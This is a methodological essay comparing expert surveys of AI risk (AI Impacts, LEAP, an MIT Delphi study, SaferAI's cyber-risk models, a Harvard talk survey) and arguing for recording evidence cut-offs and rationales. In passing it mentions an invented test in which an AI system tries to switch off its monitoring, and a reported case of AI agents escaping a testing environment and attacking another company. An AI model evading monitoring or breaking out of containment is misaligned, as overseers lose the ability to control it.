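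Saeri and colleagues' survey software filled in experts' earlier ratings to save time. This is understandable, since there were 24 risks, two scenarios, seven types of organisation or person and 14 economic sectors to rate. IDEAcology instead makes participants re-enter every number. When ratings are prefilled, an unchanged rating could mean that the expert had considered the others' arguments and rejected them, or that they had clicked past the page.

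Some of the comments are most valuable for showing where the questions were ambiguous. One expert asked whether harm meant all harm from AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The distinction matters a great deal for a risk such as discrimination, because employers and banks discriminated long before they had AI. Two experts with the same beliefs could reasonably have interpreted the question differently and put their points at different levels.

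Another comment shows a problem with the money scale. One expert wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so $20 billion falls between the two levels. But the experts were judging harm over five years, and losing $20 billion a year for five years adds up to $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins. The same belief could therefore count as catastrophic or fit no level, depending on whether the expert used the annual loss or the five-year total.

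Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after six people tried out the survey and thought it too low. They acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have imagined different policies under "pragmatic mitigations". They deliberately kept the description of those mitigations short, because a specific spending figure might have anchored the experts. A SHELF facilitator would have settled these points with the panel before anyone gave a number, but that is much easier with five experts and one quantity than with 272 experts and 24 risks.

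The comments changed how Saeri and colleagues presented the results for one risk, possible harm to AI systems themselves. None of the ten areas of harm covered it, so the instructions told the panel to adapt the column on human rights. The comments showed that experts struggled to do this and that some ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the risk out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its ratings, the lowest of any risk, as a sign that it is unimportant.

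The supplement prints three to five excerpts for each risk. Saeri and colleagues chose them for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, where "representative" means that several experts had made a similar point. The excerpts therefore give a fair picture of the panel's common arguments but leave out any argument that only one expert made. They have no identifying numbers, so readers can't match an argument to the rating it supports. Saeri and colleagues say that all the study's data are publicly available. They name most of the panel, many of them as co-authors, but don't link names to answers, which is consistent with Cooke and Goossens's guidance.

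The main text and the supplement define "consensus" slightly differently for the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, which can make the results harder to reproduce. In both, at least 90% of answers must be within one point of the median, but the share that must be exactly on the median is more than 60% in the main text and more than 50% in the supplement.

Saeri and colleagues' methods include no seed questions, and they caution that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They also suspect that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 took part. The other participants came through a public form and the team's professional networks.

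### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI's experts didn't have to judge a whole catastrophe at once. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different type of attack. Every model divides the yearly damage into four factors. In the simplest case,

H = N × F × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, F is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. With made-up figures of 10 attackers, 20 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage, H is $10 million a year.

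Separate estimates for each factor let an outside reader see where experts disagree. Two experts might both expect AI to double the damage, one because there will be twice as many attackers and the other because attacks will succeed twice as often. Their totals are identical, but their estimates of the factors show that they disagree. If new data show that the number of attackers hasn't changed, only the first expert's total has to fall. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing specific numbers, which they hope will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

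Splitting an estimate into factors can also magnify a shared mistake. If a panel overestimates each of the four factors by 50%, their product will be about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The baseline is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and it comes from threat intelligence and past cases. One specialist reviewed each baseline model. The experts then judged how the factors would change if AI reached particular scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each judgement is a conditional probability or quantity, P(H|E), where E includes a benchmark result that anyone can look up. The experts didn't have to predict when AI would reach that score. When a new system is tested, an analyst can enter its score and get a new estimate without consulting the panel again.

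That makes these estimates easier to update than any of the others, but only when benchmark results change. The link between a score and real attacks is based on what the experts believed in 2025. If companies improve their defences, the same score should imply less damage than the experts estimated.

A panel of nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for only one of the project's nine models, in two rounds with a facilitated discussion of contentious points in between. Murray and colleagues call this a modified Delphi study, though the sequence is also close to IDEA's. Most of the project's estimates came from language models simulating experts, without a human panel, and one human specialist checked all of the language models' values for implausible ones.

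The human specialists differed greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about harder benchmark tasks than about easier ones. Cooke would want seed questions in these circumstances, but the method's six steps don't include any. The analysts instead combine repeated draws from each expert's distributions into a single mixture, so they preserve the disagreement without judging who is right.

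An appendix reports observations from the panels, with about three pages on the human experts' rationales and about six on the language models'. Each judgement is about a separate factor, so a reader can at least link an argument about the chance of success to that factor instead of to the total. Other appendices contain an example of a full risk model and the parameters the language models estimated. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

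### The four records side by side

The table uses the fourth AI Impacts survey and the ninth LEAP wave.

| | AI Impacts | LEAP | MIT Delphi | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,580 published AI researchers | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | 272 AI risk experts | Nine cybersecurity experts for one model; language models at scale |
| When | December 2024 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | September to November 2025 | Published in 2025 |
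| Main harm | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Expected economic damage per year |
| Shared material | Definitions; in 2016, also an excerpt of one argument | Progress scenarios; the summary describes no dossier | Risk definitions, severity scale and two scenarios, but no evidence summary described | Baseline model and benchmark scores |
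| Reasons | None attached to the headline figures | Written rationales; the summary doesn't say if they were compulsory | Optional in the first round | Rationales from the human panel and the language models |
| Seen between rounds | Single round | Single round per wave | Histograms, comments and summaries | Facilitated discussion |
| Published about reasons | No reasons with the headline figures | Summary of arguments, with a longer analysis online | Three to five unnumbered excerpts per risk | Appendix on both sets of rationales |
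| Seed questions | No weighting by performance in the medians | No weighting by performance in the medians | None described | None among the six steps |

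## Can surveys without these records be compared?

People compare AI risk figures even when the records don't support the comparison. *Will AI End Humanity?*, an article by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, gives two estimates of 10% almost side by side. The first is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. The second, from the MIT Delphi study, is the chance of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The article introduces the second by saying that not all estimates are as alarming as the first.

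The two figures describe very different events, since killing everyone would take thousands of times as many deaths as the MIT threshold. The MIT panel also judged 24 risks separately, so its 10% isn't the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. Eighteen of the risks averaged at least 10%. If each of those had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the total should be lower, but it can't be below 21.5%, the panel's average for the most probable risk.

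### Why two figures differ

Two published probabilities can differ because of the event, the time horizon, the people, the evidence those people had, or how they weighed it. The questionnaire reveals only some of this:

| Source of difference | What the questionnaire reveals | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The wording | Rationales, to see how people understood it |
| Time horizon | The date or period, if the question gives one | Usually nothing |
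| People | Little | An account of who received invitations and who answered |
| Evidence | Only material printed in the questionnaire | The dossier, the evidence cut-off, and rationales that name sources |
| Weighing of the evidence | Nothing | Rationales |

Estimates over different time horizons can be hard to compare even when the difference is visible. If the yearly risk is constant, a probability p over t years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t) over T years. A 10% risk over five years is then a 79% risk over 75 years, and a 10% risk over 75 years is a 0.7% risk over five. But few people think the yearly risk from AI is constant, so a reader who converts one figure into the other adds an assumption that the respondents may reject. LEAP avoids this by asking separately about 2030, 2050 and 2100.

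A Swedish newspaper survey used almost the same event as AI Impacts but added a deadline. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low, and some replied that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. The deadline is visible in the question, but a median would leave out the people who declined to give a number, and their objection is a reason worth recording.

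Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the medians as 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for people who study threats to humanity's survival in general. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in this study gave roughly 3%, which matches only the AI experts' median. Readers can't tell from the medians whether the groups had different evidence or drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

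### Three ways to get the same gap

Suppose that two panels, A and B, judge the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. Both start at 5%, which is odds of 1:19. Panel B then reads about a safety test in which an AI system tried to switch off its own monitoring. B thinks this result had a probability of 0.8 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, so the result is four times likelier in the first case. By Bayes' theorem,

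new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.2 = 1/19 × 4 = 4/19,

which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Panel A finished its work a month before the test and publishes 5%. The gap of 12 percentage points comes entirely from different evidence. If someone showed A the test, A would also move to 17%.

Suppose instead that both panels have read about the test. B reasons as before, but A thinks the researchers designed the test to provoke bad behaviour, so A gives the result a probability of 0.8 whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The ratio is then 1, and A stays at 5%. The published figures are again 5% and 17%, but showing A the test would not change its estimate. The panels disagree about how often a harmless system would behave this way. Researchers could investigate that by running the test on systems they have good reason to think are harmless.

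The panels could also agree about the test but have started from different probabilities. If A started at 1.3% (odds of 1:76), a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise its odds to 4:76, or 1:19, which is a probability of 5%.

| | A starts at | A's ratio for the test | A publishes | B starts at | B's ratio for the test | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | 5% | Not seen | 5% | 5% | 4 | 17% |
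| Same evidence, read differently | 5% | 1 | 5% | 5% | 4 | 17% |
| Different starting points | 1.3% | 4 | 5% | 5% | 4 | 17% |

In the first case, the evidence cut-offs would show that A could not have known about the test. If both panels worked after the test, their dossiers would show whether the organisers had included it, though an expert might have read about it elsewhere. Only rationales would show that A considered the test and dismissed it. To identify a different starting point, a reader would also need A's estimate from before it saw the test. An IDEA study could supply that estimate if its organisers held back the dossier until the second round.

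The example also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of how far apart two panels are. Evidence with a ratio of 4 moves one panel from 5% to 17%, another from 50% to 80%, and a third from 0.1% to 0.4%. In Karger's study, the gap between 0.38% and 4.75% is only about 4 points, but the odds differ by a factor of 13. Closing that gap would take much stronger evidence than closing the gap between A and B.

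Forecasters in LEAP probably interpreted the same fact in two ways when predicting government restrictions. Some took Anthropic's withholding of Mythos as a reason to expect an early restriction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves, and they may well have had the same decision in mind. A reader who saw only the forecast dates might have guessed that the second group hadn't heard about it.

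A survey at Harvard comes closer to a case where answers are based on different evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience of a book talk in March 2026 answered before and after the event. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The 89 people who answered both times chose among seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

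The event, the horizon and the people were the same before and after, so something during that hour must have caused the change. The change was smaller than it looks from the medians. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two moved down. We would expect this pattern if the experts had already taken the arguments into account. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher number. They didn't ask for reasons, so they can't tell how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from pressure.

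Kestin and Soares also compare their audience with the 2023 AI Impacts respondents, who gave a median of 5% to a similar question. Even before the talk, the Harvard median was around 50%, or 19 times as high in odds. They list several possible causes: the audience chose to attend, AI researchers are a different population, the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, it offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey. The published methods show all of these differences, but nobody can work out how much of the gap each one explains.

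### What wording can do by itself

AI Impacts can isolate the effect of its questions because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of them. The groups therefore contain similar people with, on average, similar evidence.

The largest difference is between two questions about when machines will outperform people. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and, for 2024, Portfolio:

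| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers say they don't know why the answers are so far apart. They note that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question also comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when employers would replace every worker, although both questions are explicitly limited to what is feasible. The gap could come from the instructions or the order of questions as well as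 from the words "task" and "occupation".

A dossier would not fix this, because two groups who had read the same 50 pages about AI progress would still be answering different questions. Rationales wouldn't remove the gap either, but they would help explain it. For example, someone who wrote that patients will always want a human surgeon would evidently have been answering a question about adoption.

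The format in which people enter their forecasts also affects the results. In 2023 half the respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines doing every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. AI Impacts gave the two equal weight when combining them because it didn't know which was more accurate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the task and occupation answers as well. That would stop people from quoting only the earlier date, but the combined date would be one that neither question produced.

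Secondary accounts can replace a survey question's original wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap of about 69 years but describes the task question as asking about machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader of the review would naturally conclude that the dates differ because one milestone is much easier than the other.

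The extinction question produced smaller differences. Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions, all about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Mean | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
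| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. People may find extinction easier to imagine when the question names a mechanism.

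The medians exaggerate this effect. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. A difference between 47% and 51% of respondents giving such answers was enough to double it. The headline median also doubled between 2023 and 2024, although the share who gave 10% or more, across all three versions, rose only from about 47% to 51%. The mean for the first version rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers seem to have become only somewhat more worried.

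Much larger effects are possible. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other improbable events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

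### The case for comparing anyway

AI Impacts defends its survey partly as a record of what AI researchers think. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false, whatever the respondents' reasons were. A dossier would interfere with this aim because it could change respondents' opinions before the survey measured them. An hour of argument changed the answers of 35 of the 89 people at Harvard.

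This is a good argument against giving respondents a dossier, but a much weaker one against recording what they already relied on, because a question on a later page about sources or reasons can't change a number that someone has already submitted. The argument also covers only claims about what respondents think. A claim like "The risk is about 10%" needs rationales to support it because it treats the answers as evidence about AI, whereas "Half of the researchers who answered gave at least 10%" only reports the answers. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather people responded with further analysis than acted on the exact numbers.

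Another defence is that asking similar people the same question can show trends. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016. When it expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, researchers from the new and old venues gave similar answers. It also tests its questions by asking people to explain what they think each one means, which should catch some misunderstandings. The forecast date for every task has moved from 2061 to 2042, and changes in wording can't explain that shift.

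The trend in opinion is therefore probably real, but its direction can depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. By 2023, the date for every task was 14 years earlier than in 2016, yet the forecasts for 15 of 18 specific tasks had moved later. It is hard to see how one change in respondents' views could produce both results, and without their reasons, any explanation is a guess.

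Small changes in presentation can also interrupt a trend. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2016 question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, again with researchers who had published at leading venues. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have been less worried that year, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that the 2016 and 2019 surveys presented the definition of the AI in question differently, and the respondents may have differed too.

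Trends also go out of date. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts then took 21 months to publish its fourth survey, so its figures appeared after the MIT study's but reflect evidence that is nine to eleven months older. The respondents could not have known that Anthropic would withhold Mythos, or that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would break out of their testing environment and attack another AI company, as NDTV reports. They may have been like panel A, which reasoned soundly but did not know about the test. A reader who knows the fieldwork date can allow for this, but can't tell how many points to adjust by.

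The strongest objection is that dossiers can make studies less comparable. Researchers in the same field read many of the same papers, so two surveys without dossiers may reach people with similar evidence. If one survey then hands out a summary of AI accidents and the other a summary of progress on safety, the organisers have created a difference in evidence. Karger's result makes this more worrying, because even a short list of example odds had a very large effect.

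The objection seems right when organisers write their dossiers separately. Two surveys could share one dossier, but then any error in it would affect both, and their agreement would mean less. A safer design is to give the dossier to a random half of the respondents. The half without it would remain comparable with earlier surveys, and the difference between the halves would show the dossier's effect. If the organisers can't do that, it is better to leave the dossier out and record the evidence respondents already had.

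### What a short record would restore

Several comparisons remain valid without a dossier or rationales. Randomly assigning respondents different wordings of a question shows the effect of the wording. Asking different groups the same question at the same time, as LEAP does with experts and the public, shows whether they disagree. Repeating a question shows whether opinion has changed, if the sample and presentation stay much the same.

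Surveys mostly can't be compared if they cover different events or horizons, or use different kinds of question. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The article points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Nor can a gap between figures be explained without further records. For example, the figures 5% and 17% don't show whether panel A needs to read a test result or has already read it and found it unconvincing.

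Organisers could recover much of this with four items:

| Item | What a reader could then check |
|---|---|
| Full definition, including the horizon | Whether two figures are about the same event |
| Evidence cut-off | Whether one group could have known something the other could not |
| Two or three main sources | Whether the groups relied on the same evidence |
| One reason for the number | How a person read the evidence, and whether they understood the question |

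The organisers can supply the first two themselves, with almost no extra work for respondents. For the others, they need only ask a random sample. AI Impacts already sends most of its questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and a tenth of the 1,580 people in its fourth survey would have provided 158 sets of sources and reasons. If each set were labelled with the same anonymous ID as that person's estimate, a reader could compare the reasons of people who gave 1% with those of people who gave 25%.

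In the invented example, panel A's record might contain the entry "cut-off 1 March; no test has yet shown an AI system resisting oversight" or the entry "cut-off 1 May; the monitoring test was built to provoke this behaviour". Either entry would be enough to show whether the panels had different evidence or read the same evidence differently. A different starting point would be harder to detect, unless the organisers also asked what number each person would have given without their main source.
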